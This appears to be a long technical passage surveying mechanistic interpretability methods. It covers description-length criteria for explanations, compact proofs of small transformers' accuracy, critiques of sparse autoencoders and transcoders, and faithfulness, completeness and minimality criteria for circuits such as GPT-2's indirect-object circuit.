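For a sparse autoencoder, the explanation is a list of active latents. An explanation of a whole network must also include how its parts connect. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) extend description length to whole networks in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They treat a network as a diagram of boxes and wires, plus the function each box computes. An interpretation describes each box in human terms, and they call it compositional if readers can work out what the whole network does from those descriptions and the wiring. Descriptions based on the diagram must also agree with descriptions based on what the boxes compute, so a researcher cannot label a box by its place in the diagram without checking its behaviour.

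For an explanation E of a network's behaviour, they split the total length in two:

L(behaviour) = L(E) + L(behaviour given E)

L(E) measures the explanation's complexity. The other term measures its faithfulness by counting the bits needed to correct it until it matches the network. In ordinary statistics, researchers minimise the sum of the two terms because they don't know the process behind their data. Interpretability researchers have the network itself and can check the error directly, so Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on the error and look for the least complex explanation within that limit.

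Compositional faithfulness requires an explanation to capture the network's internal computation, not just match its outputs. For every component f that the explanation covers, a reader should be able to reconstruct from the description a function that differs from f by at most ε. This rules out descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which is true of every component but doesn't help a reader reconstruct any of them. Researchers choose how to measure the difference and on which inputs, and they can include activations produced by interventions if they want the explanation to hold causally.

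Complexity is harder to measure because it depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues replace it with an upper bound with two terms. Representation complexity, L_rep, is the number of bits needed to specify the wiring and every component. Interpretation complexity, L_int, is the number of bits needed to relate those components to concepts people have.

A compressive refinement redraws the diagram so that L_rep falls, or at least doesn't rise, while the network's function stays the same. Changing M into M′ in this way improves the explanation only if it meets their parsimony criterion:

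L_rep(M) − L_rep(M′) ≥ L_int(M′) − L_int(M)

The bits saved on wiring and components must at least make up for any added difficulty in understanding them.

The worked example is a linear network that takes 64 numbers and identifies an animal and its colour. The description length includes 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire.

| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
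| One box from inputs to outputs | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Separate animal and colour boxes, both reading a shared hidden layer | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| The same, but the colour box no longer reads the hidden layer | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last step removes one wire and eight weights, which saves 80 bits. This is like dropping b from y = 3a + 0·b. The network's function stays exactly the same only if those eight weights contribute nothing to the colour scores on any input.

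Gauderis and colleagues say that the specific constants matter less than the direction of the result. That holds for the last step, which removes both wiring and weights and so saves bits no matter how many bits each box or wire takes to describe. But the comparison with the single box depends on that number. If it were 75 instead of 16, the single box would have the shortest description of the three. So whether a detailed explanation ranks above a coarse one can depend on a constant that nobody has a principled way to set.

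Interpretation complexity raises a similar difficulty. Gauderis and colleagues prove that every compressive refinement meets the parsimony criterion if the code gives shorter descriptions to representations that are easier to interpret. The proof is sound, but a researcher who could write such a code would already know which representations people find easy to interpret. In practice, researchers guess that sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical structures are easier. Gauderis and colleagues connect this guess to a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system, although their formal results don't depend on it.

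### What should be short?

"The description" can refer to several things, and the length an unused variable adds depends on which one is meant. Suppose a network computes y = 3a + 0·b, where a and b are each a whole number from 0 to 63, with all values equally likely.

| What researchers try to shorten | What b costs |
|---|---|
| The record of activations | 6 bits per input, although b never affects y |
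| The weights needed on each input | Nothing, because b's weight can go |
| The steps of the forward pass | Nothing, once the explanation leaves out multiplying b by zero |
| A proof about every input | One check that b's weight is zero, after which 64 cases replace 4,096 |

Sparse autoencoders shorten the description of a network's activations. Parameter decomposition splits the network's weights into components and shortens the description of the weights needed on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues use parameter decomposition, but they write that they ultimately want a short description of the forward pass, the whole computation from input to output. They call the description length of the weights used "merely a proxy measure" for this.

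The proxy can fail because the same weights can take part in simple or complicated computations. Suppose five components are necessary on one input, and the network adds their contributions. On another input, five equally large components are necessary, but each pair interacts through a nonlinear function. Describing the weights takes the same number of bits in both cases, but a full explanation of the second must also describe ten interactions. Bushnaq and colleagues restrict the form of their components and add training penalties to encourage simple ones, but say they have no reason to think these choices are the best. Nobody has a general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

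Bushnaq and colleagues also accept that the shortest useful description may leave out something real. In a theoretical example, parts of a network that seem inactive can change the output, but only if someone removes a very particular combination of parts on particular inputs. They conclude that a description without those parts is mostly, but not completely, faithful to the internal computation, and that the shorter description is usually worth this loss.

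#### An objection to counting at all

Bushnaq has also argued that worrying about the trade-off between length and accuracy is premature. In this view, researchers understand how GPT-4 talks roughly as well as a 17th-century scholar would understand how a Toyota Corolla moves. The scholar needs a basic account of the combustion engine, not a shorter list of the car's plates and cables. The equivalent for language models would be a sketch of a program that could hold a conversation and that a person could write by hand, without training a network.

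Some replies doubted that such an account exists. One suggested that language models may have no key internal mechanisms, in which case a short sketch would be disappointing and only a tremendously complex explanation would be illuminating. Another pointed out that researchers who work upwards from small parts may be unable to answer the big question until they can explain arbitrary parts accurately. A third asked how much loss of performance Bushnaq would accept, and in how many lines of code. That question raises the trade-off between length and accuracy again, because a sketch is a short description that is allowed a large error.

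A contributor to a project on proofs about neural networks objected to Bushnaq that the thing to compress is the program trace, rather than the list of weights. The trace records every step the network takes on every example in its training data. A complete frame-by-frame account of the car's motion would eventually convince the scholar that the car can move, and understanding would consist of making that account short enough to grasp.

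This distinction helps with another complaint about absolute size. Sharkey's 2024 research agenda, *Sparsify*, links a sparsity penalty to a shorter mathematical description. A commenter objected that neither sparsity nor a short description length produces anything small in absolute terms. The commenter is clearly right if the dictionaries are compared with the weights alone. Twelve dictionaries of 25,000 directions each, one for each layer of GPT-2 small, would contain about 230 million numbers, while the model has 124 million weights. The dictionaries save space only when researchers count what the model does across a large dataset.

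### Proof length as a measure

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested the idea of compressing the trace. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and 8,320 weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the possible inputs.

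Running a network on all 16.8 million inputs proves its accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network, but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs that the accuracy is at least some value. They measured a proof's length by the number of operations needed to check it, and its tightness by how close the proved value came to the true accuracy. Length here corresponds to complexity, and tightness to faithfulness.

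The shorter proofs use an explanation of how the networks work. The attention head attends more to larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to. The order of the inputs hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

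This lets a proof group inputs together. For the input 12, 40, 7, 25, the proof only has to check inputs made from the maximum (40), the last number (25) and one of the other two. If the network gets all of those right, it must get the original right too. The proof also assumes the least favourable order instead of checking every order separately. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible values. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation, for instance by treating all sufficiently small numbers alike.

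| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder estimates of sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The last column shows how many free numbers are still needed to describe the network's behaviour, given what the proof assumes about its structure. Proofs based on more understanding of the network left fewer of these numbers.

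In Filan's interview with Gross, *40* (2025), Gross says that a proof without understanding that runs the model on half the inputs can prove an accuracy of at most 50%, and that this limit falls in proportion as fewer inputs are run. At that rate, 2²⁵ operations would be enough to prove an accuracy of about 0.00002%, while the cubic proof reaches 95.31%. Understanding matters more as inputs get longer, because each additional number multiplies the work of checking every input by 64. Gross estimates that checking every input for a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4.

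Gross and colleagues also tested whether a more accurate explanation of the same length gives a tighter bound. Some of their proofs assume that a single pattern, "attend more to larger numbers", accounts for the attention scores. On average, that pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next one. Networks with a higher ratio tended to have a higher proved accuracy. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, differences in the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound. This is moderate evidence, from networks that all solve one simple task in much the same way.

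*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to judge the accuracy and simplicity of explanations that researchers have found by any other method. With a proof, an explanation cannot score well merely by sounding plausible. But the measure counts only the time needed to check a proof and doesn't count the effort of studying the network and finding the proof, so a short proof may still take a great deal of work to obtain.

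#### The price of leaving things out

Under this measure, a proof that leaves out an unused variable must still show that the variable is unused, or allow for its largest possible effect. If b's weight were exactly zero, one check would show that b is unused. If the weight were 0.01, the proof could still ignore b's value, but could conclude only that y lies between 3a and 3a + 0.63.

A single gap of this size is harmless, but a network contains many. Gross and colleagues approximated four matrices in the attention calculation separately, each with a small error. They had no short argument that the errors don't reinforce one another, so they had to assume in the proof that they do. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof established nothing useful about accuracy. In the interview with Filan, Gross calls this one of the biggest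 obstacles to larger proofs. Networks contain a lot of small noise that roughly averages out, and it is hard to give a short proof that this noise has no effect in the worst case.

The framework of Gauderis and colleagues has the same problem. They write that reconstructing each component necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is true if every reconstruction is exact. But if each component may be off by ε, the errors can compound in the way Gross and colleagues found, so an explanation that describes every part accurately can still give a poor guarantee about the output.

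One option is to suppress the noise by training the network further, which Gross said some projects were trying. Another is to ask what probably happens instead of what could happen at worst. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the compact-proofs work, takes the second approach. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes explanations that fall short of proof and a method for scoring their quality. Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, drafted one such explanation for the same network that picks the largest number.

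## Explanations built from activations

The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues cover small networks that do one simple task. To explain language models, researchers more often split the activations of one layer into parts that a person can understand. A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose latents serve as the variables of the explanation.

### The training objective

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a layer's activations x into a long list of latent activations z, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's direction and adds up the results, which gives an approximation x̂:

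z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to make this quantity as small as possible, on average, over a large set of inputs:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the approximation. The second is the sum of the latent activations, weighted by λ. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) gives this as the standard objective, although some newer designs limit the number of active latents directly.

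The formula does not include anything that happens after the layer. An SAE trained on the activations of the small network y = 3a + 0·b receives the values of a and b, but not the weights 3 and 0. If the next layer computed y = 0·a + 3·b instead, the network would use b and ignore a, but training would produce the same SAE.

The SAE can even keep the wrong variable. Suppose a is 1 on a tenth of inputs, b is 5 on a different tenth, and both are otherwise 0. A latent that represents a true value s with strength z costs (s − z)² + λz. If λ is 2, the best strength is s − 1, which is 4 for b and 0 for a. The SAE therefore drops the only variable the network uses, because b is larger. (It also understates b, a known side effect of the penalty.)

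### Features of the activations and features of the model

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, make a general argument out of this. It has four premises:

1. A network's computation is organised around certain variables, the features of the model. One way to define them is as the decomposition that makes the causal graph of the whole network as simple as possible.
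2. Activations also have statistical structure. Features of the activations are the parts that account for this structure, for instance by giving the shortest description of a layer's activations in bits.
3. Some of the structure in the activations makes no difference to the computation, and some of the structure in the computation doesn't show up in the activations of any single layer.
4. A method that decomposes one layer's activations in isolation has only the activations to go on.

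Such a method will therefore probably return features of the activations, which may not be features of the model. Chughtai and Bushnaq conclude that researchers need some information about the computation before they choose features. Otherwise, the circuits they build from those features may be complicated even if the network's structure is simple.

Most of the disagreement concerns the third premise, which the post supports with invented examples. In one, a network receives pairs of numbers that always fall on a complicated curve, but treats the two numbers as unrelated. Its activations still trace a version of the curve, and a researcher could easily mistake the curve for structure the network uses. Training data contain far more regularities than a finite network can learn to use, so unused ones should be common.

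An SAE can also find the right region of activation space but divide it wrongly. Suppose the activations lie on a curve in ten dimensions. An SAE with 500 latents may give each latent a short segment of the curve, as SAEs do with the position vectors of GPT-2 small. Later layers might instead use 100 directions that are coarse along most of the curve and fine where precision matters. The activations alone don't show where precision matters.

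#### Red squares and giraffes

In another example, a layer represents four kinds of object (blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles), and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents will learn one per kind of object, because then only one latent is active at a time instead of two. Counting bits, as Ayonrinde and colleagues do, leads to the same result. If the four kinds are equally common, the latents' entropies add up to 3.2 bits per object for the four combined latents, and 4 bits for separate blue, red, square and circle latents.

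Training SAEs for sparsity does not always favor latents that represent combinations. If three items from each of two lists are present at once, describing them separately takes six active latents, while describing every pairing takes nine. Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that, in either case, the sparser description may not be the one the network uses.

Bushnaq has described a larger version of the problem, in which a network draws whatever animal a user asks for. Its first thirty layers process the request and produce about fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers use only these numbers to draw it. An SAE trained on the later layers would probably have latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might have a latent for "fat giraffe". These latents would be accurate, in that each would be active when the network draws that animal. But the drawing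 layers have no separate procedure for giraffes. If someone set the fifty numbers to suitable values, the network would draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained none. Someone who thought the network drew from a list of known animals would not expect this.

One reply to Bushnaq was that language models, unlike this network, do a huge number of tasks but only a few at once. An SAE has a limited number of latents to divide among those tasks, so training it may produce fifty latents for attributes rather than a thousand for animals. This is a reasonable point about small dictionaries, but the limit matters less as dictionaries grow.

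#### Directions left over from a calculation

In the post's last example, the network itself creates the structure. Suppose a layer approximates x² with a weighted sum of ten neurons' activations. The activations span ten dimensions, but the next layer uses only one direction, the one given by that sum. The other nine are by-products. A commenter who tried this found that principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, gave two dominant directions instead of the one the network uses. Applying PCA to the gradients, which measure how the output responds to each activation, recovered the correct direction.

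In a real network, the by-products would be harder to spot. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions at once, using overlapping sets of neurons. An SAE might return many latents that look meaningful because each seems related to some task, even though later layers use none of them individually.

#### Replies

Several commenters accepted the examples but thought the title was too strong. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that they had no conclusive argument, and pointed out that they had written "may be" in the title.

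One suggestion was to find the latents first, then test each one by changing it and checking the output. This would identify many unused latents. It is worse at showing that researchers have found the right variable, because changing a direction that is only close to one the network uses will also change the output.

Another commenter argued that several levels of description can be useful. On this view, if later layers read "red", the connections from "red square" and "red circle" will together show that, so the combined latents don't misrepresent anything. The commenter added that people need an explanation in terms they understand, such as "red square". Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that the same defence would work for individual neurons, which contain all the information in a layer with no reconstruction error. They think the whole purpose of a decomposition is to work out the network's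 variables from later computation. The commenter replied that knowing which concepts a network represents, even without knowing how it organises them, is very different from not knowing the concepts.

The commenter is right about some uses, such as monitoring a drawing network for giraffes, where a giraffe latent is ideal. But a minimal explanation depends on whether "giraffe" is one variable or a common combination of values of fifty other variables.

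There may also be no single correct level, even within one layer. In another of Bushnaq's examples, some parts of a language model look up facts about particular animals, while others respond to attributes such as size, which also apply to houses. The thousand animal directions all lie in a space spanned by fifty attribute directions, so either set accounts for the whole activation, and a dictionary that included both at full strength would count everything twice. If the dictionary contains only animals, a circuit that responds to size has a thousand small connections, while a circuit that stores a fact about elephants has fifty if the dictionary contains only attributes. This supports the commenter's view that more than one level is useful, but it is a problem for any method that looks for one dictionary per layer.

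### Feature splitting

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) illustrates feature splitting with base64, a way of writing data as text. A small SAE had one latent for base64, whereas larger ones had several, including separate latents for digits and letters. Some researchers had conjectured that a large enough SAE would find a network's true features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) treats feature splitting as a challenge to that idea, because which latents an SAE learns depends on how many the researcher chooses.

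The objective can favor splitting even if the network doesn't use the finer distinctions. Suppose the activations (a, b) are spread evenly along a quarter circle of radius 1, from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Two latents, one for a and one for b, reconstruct every point exactly, and their activations add up to 1.27 on average. With a thousand latents spaced along the arc, the SAE can reconstruct any point almost exactly by activating only the nearest one, with a strength of about 1, so the sparsity penalty falls by about a fifth. But if the next layer computes y = 3a, it uses only a, and an explanation based on the larger dictionary would have to connect y to nearly all of the thousand latents.

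Even a poor dictionary can score better than a good one if it has more latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy distribution on which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower sum of error and penalty than the best dictionary of two latents.

Splitting is therefore weak evidence about how a network organises its concepts. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* asks whether splitting shows that networks do not represent hierarchies, such as base64 and its subtypes, and argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits them. Some splits do match distinctions the network uses, but the dictionary alone doesn't show which ones.

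### Tests with random networks and random dictionaries

If SAEs mostly describe the data, they should also produce sensible-looking latents for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models, on the same models before any training, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. Some of these copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens. As a control, they gave the trained models fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

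To score the latents, they had a language model describe each one based on the text that activated it most. The language model then had to judge, from the description alone, whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the latent. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Measures of reconstruction were also broadly similar. In the smallest model, the random networks did noticeably worse.

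One possible reason is that the text is already sparse, since any given word or topic is absent from most passages. If a layer's input is x = Dz, where z is sparse, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions change, but the same sparse z still describes the result. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy networks that random nonlinear layers make their inputs look sparser. They did not determine which effect matters more.

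In random networks, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens, such as "small" or "papers", at every depth. In trained networks, they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, and one latent responded to phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture more from trained networks than from random ones, but they found that average description scores don't show it. Earlier work on one-layer language models and on chess-playing transformers had found clearer differences.

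The result shows that a latent can be easy to describe without any learned computation behind it, so a good description is no evidence that a trained network relies on the latent. The experiment doesn't directly test whether a network uses a latent. Under a strict definition, a random network uses almost every direction in its activations, because random weights are almost never exactly zero, but it does nothing meaningful with those directions.

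Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised the dictionary instead. Their main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. In one baseline, they set the decoder's directions at random and never changed them. In another, they did the same with the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, directions started at random and could move during training, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

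| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing score | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version also scored nearly as high as the trained SAE on descriptions, at 0.88 compared with 0.90. In a test of how well the single best latent identifies a concept, even the frozen decoder matched the trained SAE, at 0.70.

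The soft-frozen baseline is less random than it sounds, because its dictionary can still learn a good deal. The similarity limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which can raise its similarity to a useful direction from 0 to 0.6. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The strictly frozen versions did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, so training the directions matters, but perhaps less than the usual scores suggest.

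In the editing experiment, researchers copy some latents' values from one city to another, so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. A successful edit shows that some combination of latents covers a direction the network uses, but not that the network uses each latent individually. This is because the researchers train a mask to choose which latents to copy. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, the mask can combine several to make almost any change, even in a random dictionary.

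Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each active at a different rate. Three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most frequent ones, while accounting for about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

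There is direct evidence that networks use some latents. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared each latent's direction with the weights that turn a model's final activations into word predictions. Some latents promoted a coherent group of words, such as "ice", "frozen" and "freezer". They then set 100 of these latents per layer to zero, one at a time, on the text that activated each most strongly. The score of the word most associated with the latent typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 after removing a different latent of matched size. About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma models passed the test for coherent words, though this share depends on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose. The rest aren't necessarily unused, since a latent can also affect which positions in the text the next layer's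 attention heads attend to.

### Training on the network's output

The most direct repair is to put the output into the objective. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, did this with SAEs for GPT-2 small. They inserted the SAE's approximation x̂ into the network in place of the real activations, ran the remaining layers, and compared the resulting predictions ŷ with the original predictions y. An end-to-end SAE minimises

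KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁,

where KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and φ sets the size of the sparsity penalty. The network's weights stay fixed. For y = 3a + 0·b, an SAE trained this way has no reason to spend a latent on b.

The table compares three SAEs from the same layer that damage the network's predictions by similar amounts. The network's normal loss is 3.139.

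| SAE | Latents active per token | Latents ever active | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needs fewer than half as many active latents as the standard one for the same performance. Braun and colleagues also tried a larger dictionary and more training data for the standard SAE, but neither noticeably narrowed the gap. However, the end-to-end SAE takes 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

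They also found a specific piece of unused structure. At a later layer, 593 latents of a standard SAE formed a cluster whose directions all pointed away from the direction along which activations vary most. Only two latents of the comparable SAE trained on outputs and later layers fell in this cluster. The second SAE reproduced the direction almost perfectly for the first token of a text (a correlation of 0.996) but poorly for other tokens (0.262). When the researchers replaced the activations' component along this direction with its value from other text, at every token except the first, the predictions barely changed. The KL divergence was 0.01, the smallest for any of the thirty directions they tested. The standard SAE had represented the direction accurately because activations vary a lot along it, but the network hardly uses its exact value. However, some of the 593 latents have recognisable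 meanings, and each may also carry other information.

Training on outputs seems to reduce feature splitting too. The standard SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "goes by", while the SAE trained on outputs and later layers had latents for "by" or "from" in many contexts. But finer latents can be useful for prediction. One latent in the standard SAE responded to full stops in recipes, where words like "Then" and "Afterwards" are likely to come next, and another to full stops in technical writing, where "Additionally" is more likely.

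#### What end-to-end training still lets in

The inserted activations may produce the same output through computations in the later layers that the original network never uses, for example by relying on a transformation that exists for some other purpose. Braun and colleagues found signs of this. Activations in later layers differed much more from the originals with an end-to-end SAE than with a standard one, and retraining the end-to-end SAE from a different random seed produced quite different latents. Such latents may not describe the original network, even though they affect the modified network's output.

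The version with later layers also penalizes changes to the activations in those layers. Its latents were similar across seeds, and it kept most of the gain in sparsity. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty also makes the SAE represent some unused structure. If a network copies b to the next layer and never reads it, this SAE has to preserve b again.

Neither version would rule out the giraffe latent. A single latent that sets all fifty of the drawing network's numbers to their giraffe values reproduces the drawing perfectly. Fifty separate latents also reproduce it, but their sparsity penalty can be up to about seven times as high, because fifty equal activations add up to about seven times the length of the combined vector. Comparing outputs removes variables that have no effect, but it can't separate variables that the network uses independently if a combined latent has a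 lower sparsity penalty.

### Transcoders

A transformer alternates between attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. A transcoder is a sparse substitute for an MLP. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but takes the MLP's input x and learns to predict its output:

‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes SAEs, which show what a network represents at some point, from transcoders, which show how a layer transforms that representation. A transcoder can leave out anything in the input that doesn't affect the MLP's output, but it must reproduce even the parts of that output that later layers never use. For example, if an MLP computes network C's unused cell number, the transcoder must compute it too.

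An explanation can also retain structure from the data that the network doesn't use. A commenter on Chughtai and Bushnaq's post imagined an MLP that rotates a plane, and data that lie on a curve in that plane. A transcoder would learn a separate latent for each segment of the curve and predict the rotated segment, although the MLP applies the same rotation to every point in the plane. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that ordinary transcoders have this problem, as well as the problem with combinations like "red square".

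*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found many latents whose encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of a single neuron in the MLP that the transcoder replaces. In the later layers of Gemma models, these latents made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary, depending on the model's size, but 58% to 83% of all latent activations.

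The neuron features were more stable across training seeds than the other latents. In a transcoder with about 32,000 latents, 94% of the neuron features had a close match in a transcoder trained from another seed, compared with roughly 9% of the rest. The other latents also poorly matched the MLP's Jacobian, which records how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then built an alternative to the transcoder by keeping only an MLP's most active neurons and training a linear map to correct their combined output. This version reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than transcoders did but stayed closer to the model's original predictions. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear map's training took the model's predictions into account and a transcoder's normally doesn't. When they added further terms to the neuron version,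 its reconstruction of the MLP's output improved but its predictions did not. This is stronger evidence that some of what a transcoder learns in order to reconstruct an MLP probably makes no difference to the model's behaviour.

Transcoders pick up concepts that individual neurons miss. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for latents that detect particular two-word phrases, and checked the text that activated each candidate most. The transcoder's latent responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while individual neurons in the same kind of model almost never did. This shows that the latents distinguish the phrases, but it doesn't show that the network uses the distinction.

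## Circuits with no superfluous parts

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe a network through latents that researchers train separately. Circuit research instead uses the network's own parts, such as attention heads, neurons and the connections between them. Researchers look for a subset of these parts that is enough to produce one behaviour. The full network is always enough, so a circuit is informative only if it leaves out most of the parts.

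### Finding and pruning a circuit

Researchers choose a task, a measure of performance, and the kind of part to consider. They score each part by how much ablating it changes performance, remove the low-scoring parts, and run what remains to check that it still produces the behaviour. For tasks with a right and a wrong answer, a common measure is the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. A logit is the score a language model gives a possible next token.

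Scoring the parts one at a time takes at least one run of the network per part, which is slow when the parts are connections. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from gradients:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a,

where a is a part's activation, a′ its replacement and m the performance measure. The estimate is exact for y = 3a, but for y = a² it predicts that replacing 2 with 0 will lower y by 8, when the true drop is 4. Averaging the gradient over several points between a and a′ reduces the error. Researchers can also give every part a gate and train all the gates together, keeping performance high with as few open gates as possible. This takes account of parts that matter only in combination, which single scores can miss.

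A removed part still has to pass some value to the parts that read it.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Information that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | None |
| Mean | The part's average over reference inputs | Whatever is constant across those inputs |
| Resampling | The part's value on another input | Whatever the two inputs have in common |

Suppose a part outputs −1 or +1 equally often, and the next layer squares it, so the result is always 1. Zero and mean ablation both insert 0, a value the part never produces, so the result drops to 0. Resampling inserts −1 or +1, so the result stays at 1, and only this method shows that the network ignores the sign.

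But resampling can also hide a part the network needs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., 2025) describes a task in which a model has to remember whether a Python variable is a set or a string. If the replacement values come from a paired prompt with the same variable name, the parts that copy the name receive the value they already had, so they appear unnecessary. Mean ablation over general text shows that these parts are needed. But when Gao and colleagues drew replacements from the whole range of training text, their circuits had much more trouble passing than with mean ablation. They accept mean ablation, the weaker test, because its unnatural values should harm a circuit's performance more often than they help it.

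### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed the criteria that most later work on circuits starts from. In their task, a sentence mentions Mary once and John twice, and GPT-2 small has to finish it with "Mary". The model gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference is 3.56.

In Wang and colleagues' account, some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Wang and colleagues count each head only at the token positions where it does its job, so they give the circuit's size as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. They left the MLPs in place. The 26 heads are not the whole mechanism, because the model can't do the task when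 every MLP after the first is removed.

For mean ablation, they averaged activations over prompts that each contained three different names. Averaging over the original prompts would have preserved the information that one name is repeated, which is most of what the circuit must compute.

Let F(C) be the average logit difference with everything outside the circuit C ablated, let M be the full model, and let C \ K mean C without the parts in K. The criteria are:

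- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every set K of parts in C.
- Minimality: for every part v in C, there is a set K of other parts in C for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

A simpler rule for minimality would be that removing any one part must worsen the circuit's performance. This rule fails when a network runs two identical paths and answers "yes" if either path does. Removing one part breaks only one path, and the other still gives the right answer, so every part looks superfluous. A researcher who prunes by this rule will delete one whole path and then find that every part of the other is necessary. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete, because the network uses both paths.

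The set K fixes this because, once the researcher removes one path, every part of the other matters. A circuit with both paths therefore passes, so it can be both complete and minimal, which the simpler rule doesn't allow. This matters for GPT-2 small, which has backup heads that copy the name when the main name movers are missing.

The appendix to the study lists the set K for each head. The table shows five of the 26.

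| Role of the head | Heads removed first | Logit difference before | After | Change as share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the repeated name | The other two in its class | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| Lowers the right name's score | The other one in its class | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26% |
| Steers attention from the repeated name | The other three in its class | 1.01 | 0.24 | 22% |
| Copies the remaining name | The other two in its class | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
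| Backup copier | Name movers and heads that lower the score | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

Every head in the circuit changes the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This criterion is easy to meet because each head needs only one set K that works, and with 26 heads there are 2²⁵ (about 34 million) to choose from. The criterion also ignores the direction of the change, so one name mover passes even though removing it after the other two improved performance.

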